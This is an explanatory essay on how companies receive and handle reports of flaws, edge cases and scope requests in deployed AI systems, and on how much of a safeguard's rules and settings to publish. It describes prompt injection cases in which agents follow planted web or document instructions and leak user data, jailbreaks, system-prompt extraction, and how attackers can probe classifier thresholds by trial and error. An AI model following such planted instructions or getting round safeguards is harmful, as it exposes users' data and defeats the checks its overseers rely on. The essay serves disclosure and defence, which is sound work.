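# Reporting flaws, edge cases and requests for changed limits in deployed AI systems, and the risk that reports help attackers

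## What people report about deployed AI systems, and how this differs from reporting software bugs

Companies that offer AI systems to the public learn about many of the systems' faults from outsiders such as customers, academic researchers and professional security testers. Flaw reporting means receiving these reports, checking them and acting on them. It grew out of computer security, where software firms have taken bug reports from strangers for about three decades. It now also covers problems that computer security never had to deal with, such as bad medical advice or the refusal of legitimate work. A reporter is anyone who sends such a report, a developer is the company that builds the underlying model, and a deployer is a company that offers a product built on that model. The developer and deployer may be different firms.

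Take an invented company that does both, and three reports that reach it on one morning.

A customer reports a problem with the company's browsing agent, a version of its assistant that opens web pages and acts on them. She had asked it to compare hotels. One page contained instructions meant for AI agents rather than human visitors, and the agent followed them and sent her name and home city to the page's owner. She noticed only because she read the agent's log.

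A father writes that he asked a company's AI assistant twice how much paracetamol to give his feverish 20-month-old, and that it answered the first time and refused the second. The company's published rules for the assistant conflict here. Under one, the assistant should give the dose printed on the packet of any medicine sold without prescription, and this packet prints a dose for that age. Under another, it should give no doses for children under two and refer parents to a doctor.

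A security tester at a hospital writes that she wanted help checking her employer's servers for a known weakness, but a classifier stopped her. A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. She encloses a letter from the hospital and asks the company to lift the block for her account.

"Flaw" is the broadest word for what such people report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Whatever makes the browsing agent act on a stranger's text is a flaw. The leak of the customer's data is an incident, meaning a real-world event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has already happened. The flaw remains after the incident, and the agent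 will encounter other hostile pages. The flaw is also a vulnerability because someone with bad intent could use it.

The father has found an edge case, a situation that the rules did not foresee, or in which they conflict or give a plainly wrong result. It is also a flaw, since the assistant breaks one rule or the other whatever it answers. But nobody is attacking anything. A safety engineer would call this a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, here a child getting too much medicine or none. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, and assign the first to safety engineers and the second to security professionals. On their form, the reporter distinguishes the two by answering whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The reporter also answers whether harm has already happened and whether the report involves child sexual abuse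 material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely holding the evidence may be a crime.

The hospital tester's case doesn't fit this scheme well. Her blocked request is a false positive, a legitimate request that a safeguard stops. She wants the system's limits changed, either for everyone or only for herself, which makes her report a scope request. The classifier may have worked as its designers intended, since a burglar could have typed the same words. The company might grant her verified access, which means looser safeguards for users who have proved who they are and what they do.

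### How software firms came to take reports from strangers

People in software security have argued for decades over how to handle flaws that outsiders find. In November 1988, after the Morris worm spread across the early internet, Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) to coordinate the response to such events. By 1993, members of the Bugtraq mailing list were discussing vulnerabilities in public. In October 1995, Netscape launched an early bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, by offering rewards to people who found defects in a test version of its browser. These dates come from *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a documented history on the website of disclose.io, a project that standardises disclosure terms.

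Some researchers wanted to publish everything immediately, while many vendors preferred silence until they had a fix. CERT/CC (2000) compromised by deciding to publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, with earlier or later dates in special cases such as active exploitation. It would not distribute exploits, the working methods of attack, because in its experience few people benefit from them compared with the number harmed by malicious users. It also considered silence unsafe, because researchers who saw no qualified disclosure often felt they had to go public themselves to pressure the vendor to act.

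Coordinated disclosure grew from this. It means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed time. Many people used to call it "responsible disclosure", until Microsoft dropped the phrase in 2010 to remove the moral judgement. Bugcrowd and HackerOne, two firms that run bounties for other companies, both date from 2012. The first international standards followed in 2013 and 2014. Many organisations now run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which provides a published channel and rules for reporting vulnerabilities but doesn't pay for reports. The Pentagon has had a permanent one since 2016, and a 2020 directive requires US federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies.

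Reporters also feared lawsuits. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban a researcher who tests in good faith and keeps to the rules. In 2014 Bugcrowd published a template in which a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its guidelines, and in 2018 Dropbox went further by declaring such research "authorized" under the main US anti-hacking law. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of covered products to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities.

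The procedures for reporting software bugs suit a bug that reappears whenever someone repeats the same steps, breaches security, and goes away when the vendor releases a patch.

### Where AI flaws depart from software bugs

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two positions on whether AI vulnerabilities need separate treatment. One is that they are special because they exploit rules that a system has learned from data, outside the threats that security teams normally plan for. The other is that only the outcome counts, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or on a language model. The second position works well for the hotel customer's complaint, but it helps less once the company tries to reproduce or repair the fault.

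Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on the next run. Some errors are also expected. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) give the example of a spam filter in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. A report that one message slipped through is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may need nothing more than the next scheduled retraining, but a repeatable way of getting past the filter deserves a report. Developers cannot accept some other failures even once, and someone has to judge everything in between case by case.

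In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how irregularly such faults occur. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, as happened to the hotel customer. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of everyday risk. Many of the successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same models. Reruns worked comparatively well on the Claude and GPT families, but even there the researchers reported only that at least 50% succeeded.

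Intermittent faults are hard to confirm. If a fault shows up in one run out of 200, a developer who repeats the reporter's steps 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing nothing (0.995 to the power of 100 is about 0.61). Yet if the same conditions occur 100,000 times a day in the deployed product, the fault will appear about 500 times a day. Failing to reproduce a fault is therefore much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than it is for ordinary software. Cattell and colleagues add that most consumer models run on the company's own servers and that users cannot see which version answered them. After the company changes the model, nobody outside can repeat the original test.

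*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never fully remove the weakness that prompt injection exploits. In this attack, text that a language model reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to deceive it. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that by making the database treat such text as data, whatever it contains. A language model can't enforce this division because it receives the user's instructions and the hostile web page as one stretch of text, from which it predicts the next fragment. David C concludes that developers should make attacks rarer and limit what a deceived system can do.

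Sometimes limiting the damage is enough. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a real case like the hotel customer's, in which Ayush Paul built a web page that got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the hole by restricting which links the browsing tool could follow. This restriction is in the software around the model and works the same way every time. Other cases have no such convenient place for a repair. Willison also describes hidden instructions that copy themselves from one Word document to the next through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. No mitigation covered the whole class of attack 144 days after the private report to Microsoft.

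Models have become much harder to fool since then. Willison cites a test that Anthropic commissioned, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's mid-2026 models in the protected mode of its coding agent. Later the same month, the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on that mode which, by his account, works 80% of the time. The attack exploited the agent's working environment and planted no instructions for it to follow, so strictly it is a related flaw rather than an injection. A company that ran only the first test would still have underestimated its exposure.

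Cattell and colleagues note that when the fault lies in the model itself, the remedy may be to retrain it, change its architecture or narrow the product's purpose. Adding a filter is quicker, and is a common response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards (a universal jailbreak works across many requests). David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can keep rewording them. A broader filter catches more rewordings but also blocks more innocent users, so a company that tightens its classifier after a jailbreak report should expect more letters like the hospital tester's.

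**The same flaw can affect several developers' models.** Software from different companies can share a flaw because it uses the same component, but AI models from different companies can share a flaw without sharing any code. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to weaker ones, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Contestants could reuse a successful attack on other models, which may inflate these figures, though hardly enough to account for them. Someone who reports a flaw to one company may therefore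 have found a flaw in several companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues observe that recipients do not pass reports on by default. Some people report a flaw to each company themselves. In August 2026 Willison described a method of recovering the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers had reported it to all three companies, and afterwards it no longer worked.

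An AI system can cause harm without a breach of security. The software industry's shared catalogue of vulnerabilities accepts only weaknesses that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, which excludes a chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine or a hiring model that marks down one group of applicants. Cattell and colleagues proposed the word "flaw" for this reason. But they define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, which depends more on the developer's documents than the definition Longpre and colleagues use.

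Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 public incidents and found that most incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academics mostly dealt with technical vulnerabilities. Many vendors decline jailbreak reports. The incidents come from a database that journalists, users and researchers contribute to, so visible harms are probably overrepresented, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large mismatch.

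The content of these reports is also harder to judge. An outsider can collect damning examples from a moderation system that is working within its expected error rate. The company can also dismiss a sound complaint by citing statistics that outsiders can't check. Cattell and colleagues consider both a loss to the public, and propose an independent panel to decide such disputes.

### What a report gives away

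Anyone who reads a report that lets a developer fix a fault also learns where the fault is. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) warn in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that announcing a problem without a remedy can give an adversary an advantage for as long as the remedy is missing. That period normally ends for a software bug, but it may not for a fault that the developer can only make rarer. A jailbreak report also leaves the attacker less work than a bug report does, because the steps that reproduce a jailbreak are usually the jailbreak itself, and anyone who can paste text can use them.

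Even the milder reports carry some of this risk. The father's account shows that the assistant may give a dose if asked twice, which would interest someone looking for a harmful dose. If the company tells the hospital tester exactly why the classifier blocked her request, it also reveals how to word a request that passes.

Keeping flaws secret also has drawbacks. Householder and colleagues point out that if one person can find a flaw, so can another, and the second person may tell nobody. Other developers whose systems have the same flaw also don't learn about it. Pooling reports would help them learn, but Longpre and colleagues, who favour sharing, concede that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their system keeps no copies of reports by default.

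Dziemian and colleagues shared different parts of their findings with different groups. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and the British and American government AI institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. Because attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones, outside researchers can study that sample at fairly low risk.

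### From discovery to publication

Householder and colleagues divide the life of a report into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The hotel customer makes her discovery when she finds the odd entry in her log. She then reports it to the company or to a coordinator, a third party that passes information between those concerned and is most useful when the same flaw affects several developers' systems. Staff validate the report by repeating her steps many times, for the reasons above. In triage, they sort reports by validity, urgency and owner. The owner may be the team behind the browsing tool, the people who train the model or, if the company only deploys the model, another firm. Remediation follows, and its form depends on the fault.

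In the guide, the public learns of a vulnerability before the last phase, because customers have to know about a patch to install it. A company that runs its assistant on its own servers can instead change the system first and publish afterwards, which makes publishing less dangerous. This no longer works once other people have downloaded the model and are running their own copies.

The father's report goes through the same process but needs a different kind of repair. Someone has to decide which of the two rules takes priority, and the company then has to publish the new rule because parents rely on it. The tester's request ends in a decision about her account, which she needs to know but the public may not. Householder and colleagues consider a case closed when no one has any work left to do on it and no one else needs to be told. If the developer has only made a flaw rarer, a new model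 or a new wording of the attack can reopen the case.

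## Publishing the system's rules and limits: how much detail to give

The father who asked about paracetamol could report a contradiction because the company had published both of its rules on medicine doses. If it had published neither, he could have reported only that the assistant answered once and refused once. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, for a similar reason. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a clear public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. But attackers can also read the document and look for gaps in it.

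A company can publish or withhold four layers of information about a limit: its purpose, the rule, how the company enforces it, and the exact settings of the safeguard. The paracetamol rule is meant to protect small children from overdoses. Under the rule, the assistant must not give doses for children under two. The company might enforce this by training the model to refuse, running a classifier over its answers, and having staff review suspicious accounts. The settings include the score at which the classifier blocks an answer and the number of blocked requests after which the company suspends an account.

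### What users and attackers learn from each layer

Knowing a rule's purpose helps an honest user most when the rule doesn't fit the case. A mother whose doctor has already prescribed a dose for her 23-month-old can argue that the rule was never meant to stop her from checking the dose. Attackers gain very little, since anyone can guess why a company worries about overdoses. OpenAI's Model Spec opens with the company's general goals, such as preventing serious harm, which OpenAI uses to settle unclear cases. Anthropic publishes a constitution, which explains how it wants its Claude models to behave and why, and a separate usage policy on what customers may not do with them.

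Users who can read a rule can check whether the system broke it. OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that two readers would agree whether a given answer complies. It adds short examples of good and bad answers, usually to requests near a boundary. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Where two rules may conflict, OpenAI tries to say which takes priority. The father's company had failed to do this. The Model Spec also separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can change by asking. Users who know that a rule is a default won't file a scope request to change it.

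Even a precise rule doesn't always show whether the system is faulty. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model that breaks a rule may not have been trained to follow it yet. Dates help because a reporter can check whether a fault came before or after a change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), for example, record an update of 18 August that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

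Attackers who read a published rule learn where the company wants the boundary to be, but not where the safeguards fail. Vague rules have a drawback too. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of people who moderate online platforms, one interviewee said that users break unclear rules more often because they don't know what is acceptable.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, both states rules and helps enforce them. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and doesn't treat a trick that makes Claude reveal them as a cybersecurity risk. Publishing them also spares the company many reports about leaked prompts. If a deployer's prompt contains a password, however, the same trick is a security risk.

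In July 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of enforcement for Claude Fable 5, a model that it had withdrawn and then released again. The account sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and explains what the model's classifiers should do with each:

- They should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- They should block high-risk "dual use" work, which helps attackers and defenders alike, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting it to people it trusts. Penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission, belongs here.
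- They should allow many low-risk dual-use requests, such as finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic acknowledges that it still blocks a large fraction of these as a "safety margin".
- They should leave benign work such as debugging alone, and any blocks there are probably false positives.

A list like this would have changed the hospital tester's letter. She would have seen that a request only to scan for a known weakness probably fell within the safety margin, and that the company meant to block requests for help breaking in to prove the weakness was real. In either case, she would have known that the classifier was doing roughly what the company intended and that she needed verified access more than a repair. Attackers learn less from the list because they already assume the company will try to block ransomware.

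Such lists go out of date. The July list includes taking malware apart to study it among benign uses. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, says that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. The help page covers newer models, so both statements may be correct. If a classifier interrupts a user's analysis, the user still can't tell from these statements whether to report an error.

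The exact settings help honest users least, since the tester could use them only to reword her request, as an attacker would. *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (2026), a study of reporting systems in video games, suggests publishing overall statistics on moderation instead. Anthropic disclosed that it had given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, but not how much wider.

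### The argument that people will game published rules

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, point out that decision-makers usually can't observe what they want to know. A police officer who wants to know whether a driver is carrying drugs sees only proxies, visible signs that have tended to accompany drug running in the past. One set of American police guidelines mentioned a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A courier who learns this can add keys and clear out the car.

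Bambauer and Zarsky describe four ways of gaming a system: avoiding it, changing one's conduct, giving it false information, and swamping it with misleading cases. Designers can respond by using more proxies, changing them often, choosing ones that people can't easily alter, publishing less, or making it harder to test the system repeatedly. Gaming takes time and knowledge, and some people are unwilling to lie, so an easily gamed system favours people with the means and few scruples. Secrecy doesn't necessarily correct this. Bambauer and Zarsky observe, for example, that large drug operations know more about where police stop cars than innocent travellers do.

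Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that harmful gaming is possible only under fairly narrow conditions. The proxy an algorithm uses has to be loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about, people have to be able to change it and find it worth doing so, and the change has to produce a wrong decision. For example, a borrower who starts paying her debts on time because she has read that it raises her credit score has become a better borrower. Cofone and Strandburg recommend telling people what an algorithm tries to predict and often which facts it uses, while withholding the weight of each fact, as banks already do. They also warn that decision-makers may exaggerate the threat of gaming to hide bias or avoid scrutiny.

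Most of their examples involve facts that are hard to fake, such as income or a criminal record. Words are very easy to change, and a classifier that sees only a conversation has little other evidence. Bambauer and Zarsky therefore have the stronger case about the exact settings of such a classifier. Cofone and Strandburg have the stronger case about purposes and rules, because a user who reads a rule and follows it has done what the company wanted. They would even defend the hospital tester if she reworded a legitimate request to get it past the classifier, since this would correct the classifier's mistake.

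### What happens when people have to guess the rule

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of this contest. In its models, a decision-maker chooses a rule, and people then alter their details, which takes effort or money, to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their own guess at the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the published rule. If the price is positive, the decision-maker makes fewer errors by publishing the rule.

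They tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, with a classifier built to withstand applicants who know how it works. When simulated applicants had to infer the rule from a handful of past decisions, the error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than when they knew it. With 4,096 past decisions, it was still about 4 points higher. The classifier had a high approval threshold because its designers expected qualified applicants to adjust their details to meet it, but applicants who guessed the rule wrongly adjusted the wrong details or didn't adjust enough.

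Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar result for people who know only earlier versions of the rule. A number γ between 0 and 1 represents how much weight these people give to older versions. In some cases, the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

These results don't show that an AI company should publish its classifier's settings, because Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly even after people had adjusted to it. Such a rule may not exist for a text classifier, since a burglar can type exactly what the hospital tester types. The loan experiment is better evidence about publishing the rules themselves, because honest people need to know what the company expects of them.

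A company can also publish partial information about its rules. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this sometimes gives more accurate decisions than publishing everything. In one of its examples, the effort an unqualified person needs to pass for a qualified one equals three quarters of the benefit of approval. If she knows the exact rule, faking is worthwhile. Suppose instead that the decision-maker reveals only that it uses one of two rules, and she thinks them equally likely. Faking now has a 50% chance of working, so the benefit she can expect is less than the effort required. Employers do something similar when they tell candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions.

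Uncertainty deters her only because a failed attempt would cost her something. If faking were free, she would try it at any odds.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can replace a key far more easily than a whole cipher. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calling it "open design". They added two practical reasons, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog (2005). Outsiders can review an open mechanism without weakening it, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Ghalme and colleagues mention an example that supports the second reason, a German project in which members of the public pooled their data to work out a secret credit-scoring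 formula.

AI safeguards have nothing quite like a cipher key. A modern key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, whereas people can get past AI safeguards by trial and error, as contestants did in the prompt injection competition. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason not to rely on a secret cutoff, but it doesn't ensure that a safeguard will still work once the cutoff is published. The closest equivalent to a key is the user's account, which the company can check, watch and cancel.

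### How much secrecy costs an attacker

An example with invented numbers shows when secrecy helps. An attacker tries one wording after another to get an answer that a classifier blocks. One attempt in 200 succeeds if the classifier's settings are secret, and one in 20 if they are public, because the attacker can guess better. Each attempt costs one cent.

If attempts are independent, the average number needed is one divided by the success rate, which is 200 with secret settings and 20 with public ones. When nobody monitors accounts, the attack costs $2 with secret settings and 20 cents with public ones, so secrecy makes it ten times as expensive but adds only $1.80.

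Suppose the company suspends any account after ten blocked requests, and each new account costs the attacker $20. With secret settings, the chance that all ten attempts on an account fail is 0.995^10, or about 95%, so the attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. With public settings, the chance is about 60%, so two or three accounts are usually enough.

| Average cost of one success | Settings secret | Settings public |
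|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Suspension after ten blocked requests | about $410 | about $50 |

Secrecy now adds about $360 to an attacker's costs. Monitoring adds more, because an attacker who knows the settings but faces suspensions pays about 25 times as much as one who has to guess the settings but faces no suspensions. A company that can afford only one of the two should monitor accounts.

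The suspension has to come quickly. If it comes only after 200 attempts, the cost with secret settings drops from $410 to about $34. A moderator quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* makes the same point about scammers, who may find a scam worthwhile if they have three days before anyone stops them.

Real attackers can also do better than independent guesses, because they can learn from each refusal. In a number-guessing game, ten guesses are enough to find any number from 1 to 1,000 if each answer is "higher" or "lower". Similarly, a refusal message that reveals how close a request came to the limit can give away a secret setting. Attackers also share what they find, so the first may pay $410 and the rest nothing until the company changes the safeguard. Anyone who has downloaded a model can test their own copy without risking an account.

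Monitoring also catches honest users. If the hospital tester sends 40 legitimate requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks one in 20, she reaches ten blocks in five days and loses her account. A company that suspends accounts automatically needs to warn people first and let them appeal.

### What to publish

AI companies should normally publish a system's purposes and rules in full, describe enforcement only in outline, and keep exact settings private. Many companies outside AI already do something like this. *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale* (2026) found that games' published codes describe the procedures players use more specifically than the systems behind those procedures.

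| Layer | What to publish | Signs of too little | Signs of too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm that each rule should prevent | Staff and users can't agree how a rule applies to a new case | Attackers copy the stated reasons into their cover stories |
| Rule | The dated text, with examples, priorities and the defaults users can change | Many reports complain about intended behaviour | The text includes trigger words or cutoffs |
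| Enforcement | The kinds of request that classifiers block, the existence of monitoring, and how to appeal | Blocked users can't tell a mistake from a policy | Attackers regularly stop just short of a review |
| Settings | Overall error rates and the direction of major changes | Outsiders can't check whether the company blocks too much | Bypass attempts start to succeed sooner after publication |

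A company can spot these signs more easily with two figures it can collect itself. One is the share of reports that staff close as "working as intended". If it is high, users probably can't find the rules or can't understand them. The other is the success rate of bypass attempts before and after each publication, which in the invented example would jump from one in 200 to one in 20. A real jump could also come from an unrelated new attack, so staff should check whether the successful attempts used the published details.

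Cofone and Strandburg's analysis suggests a fair test for a company that refuses to publish something because people would game it. The company should be able to name a feasible step that the information would help an attacker take. It could easily do this for a classifier's cutoff, but it would struggle to do so for the order of priority between two rules on paracetamol, and parents need to know that order.

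## Deciding which reports to accept

A company that has published its system's rules still has to tell people which breaches it wants to hear about. Security teams call this list the scope of a reporting programme, which is unrelated to scope requests. Staff investigate reports that are in scope and often pay for them, and they may close the rest after a brief look. Most existing programmes would accept the hotel customer's report and close the other two that reached the invented company the same morning.

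Few companies could investigate every report. Meta received nearly 10,000 in 2024 and paid rewards for nearly 600 of them, or about 6% (Meta, *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). A surge of automated submissions led Google to stop taking product reports in its open-source programme (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). Some good reasons for not paying for a report are poor reasons for refusing to receive it, but policies often leave unclear whether "out of scope" means that the company won't pay or that it doesn't want the report at all.

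### What 264 vendors accept

The best evidence on current practice comes from Piao and colleagues, who examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors in 2025. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and left out those that had only added a chatbot to their website. They then searched for each company's policy on bounty platforms, in the contact files that many websites keep for security researchers, and through search engines. They found 168 documents, some only a few lines long.

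Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The researchers also traced 205 changes through archived copies of the policies. The oldest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

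Some 36% of the vendors had no reporting channel at all, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies that build models did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

- They called 46 vendors proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explained in detail what they wanted. Another 29 only listed AI products or types of attack, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing.
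- They called 115 silent, because their policies covered ordinary software and had not been updated for AI. Silence isn't always refusal. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, didn't mention AI, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code.
- They called 103 restrictive, though only seven of these explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 were the companies with no channel, and many of them may be young firms that haven't got round to setting one up.

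The policies that did mention AI treated some types of flaw very differently from others. The figures below show how often vendors declared each type in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
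| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small. If two of the eight vendors that refuse jailbreaks started accepting them, the share would rise from 27% to 45%. The order of the rows is more reliable than any percentage, and it suggests that vendors readily accept a flaw when the policy describes what an attacker could do to a customer, but are much less willing when it describes a bad answer. Written policies may differ from what staff do, as Cursor's did, and ten vendors ran private programmes whose scope outsiders couldn't see.

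Piao and colleagues compared these policies with 320 incidents, and content safety accounts for a smaller share of those incidents than their summary suggests. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% and misinformation 15%, or 41% together. The technical flaws that vendors prefer to hear about made up a similar share, with 29% for security weaknesses and a lack of capability or robustness, and 11% for breaches of privacy. Yet only about 5% of vendors accept reports on content safety, which leaves almost nowhere to report a large group of known harms.

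### Vendors' reasons for refusing reports

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors said that the flaws lacked demonstrable impact, seven that the behaviour was expected, five that they couldn't reproduce the flaws reliably, four that the risk was low, and two that they couldn't fix the flaws.

"Expected" can mean that the company wants the behaviour or only that it can predict it. OpenAI wants its models to write a business plan for a tobacco company, so a complaint that a model wrote one is not a flaw report. Companies can also predict that their language models will invent some facts, but nobody wants them to. The father's company could have predicted that an assistant with two conflicting rules would waver between them, but it should not close his report for that reason. A company should call behaviour expected only if it can point to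 a published rule that requires it.

The argument from impact is stronger. If a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, only that user sees the result. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) applies a broader version of this argument to jailbreaks, explaining that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Discounting such flaws makes sense in ordinary web security, where someone who attacks only their own account harms nobody else. It works less well for AI systems, because a person who gets instructions for a poison from a chatbot is not the likely victim, and the harm happens outside the session. A better test is whether the answer gives the user something dangerous that they couldn't easily have found elsewhere. Google (2023) already used this test in its first scope table for AI, which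 excluded harmful answers that were available online.

Companies have good reason to complain that some reports are hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox write that even a good report with a clear video is sometimes not enough, partly because closely related models can answer the same question differently. A company may reasonably refuse to pay for a fault it can't confirm, but it should keep the report, since ten unconfirmed reports of the same fault are stronger evidence than one.

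Vendors who say a flaw can't be fixed are often right, but that is seldom a good reason to refuse a report. Google argued that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and OpenAI told researchers that problems with its models were not separate vulnerabilities that it could fix directly. Developers may never fully remove prompt injection either. Yet 10 vendors accepted reports of prompt injection and 4 refused them, while only 3 accepted reports of jailbreaks and 8 refused them. The difficulty of fixing the flaws can't explain this difference. A likelier explanation is that prompt injection harms the vendor's own customers, while a jailbreak may harm anyone.

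In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google says that abuse risks are often inherent to product features. It adds that such features need protections against large-scale misuse, and it accepts reports of abuse risks for that purpose. Piao and colleagues took their title from the sentence about inherent risks, which they cite as a reason for exclusion. Anthropic applies reasoning similar to Google's to jailbreaks in its *Model safety bug bounty program*. Participants can report universal jailbreaks at any time, although Anthropic can't rule out that there will always be another.

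Google's most persuasive reason is that its bounty pays the first person to report a flaw, and Brown and Jaycox say it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. If one tester hides a request in a poem and another hides it in a song, the company has to decide whether it owes one reward or two. This is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't prevent Google from reading the reports.

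Rejecting a report also affects what the reporter does next. Google pays a reward only if the reporter gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing, but this condition gives a researcher no reason to wait if the flaw isn't eligible for a reward. The researcher may also take the report elsewhere, for example to 0DIN, an outside programme that pays for jailbreaks of other companies' models. 0DIN also excludes some reports, including ways of getting some models to discuss illegal drugs.

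### What the largest programmes accept now

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the bounties of seven developers. Anthropic was the only one with a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google accepted some kinds of abuse but not jailbreaks, and Meta accepted only privacy and security issues. OpenAI had let safety researchers apply for early access to new models but had not announced any payments.

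OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It accepts reports of abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, in three areas. The first is agents. OpenAI accepts reports that text planted by an attacker can hijack a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and of other harmful actions if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. The second area is proprietary information, such as answers that reveal details of how a model reasons. The third is account integrity, which includes ways to evade a ban. Flaws that give users access to data or functions beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's older security bounty. If a reporter picks the wrong programme, staff can move the report to the other.

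Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, to which researchers can apply. This lets it choose who looks for dangerous answers, but someone who stumbles on one between campaigns can't be sure that OpenAI will consider their report. OpenAI may also reward reports of flaws outside the programme's categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and specific steps would remedy it. It now judges whether a flaw can be fixed for each report, where it previously ruled out the whole class. Even a serious flaw could still be rejected if only retraining would fix it.

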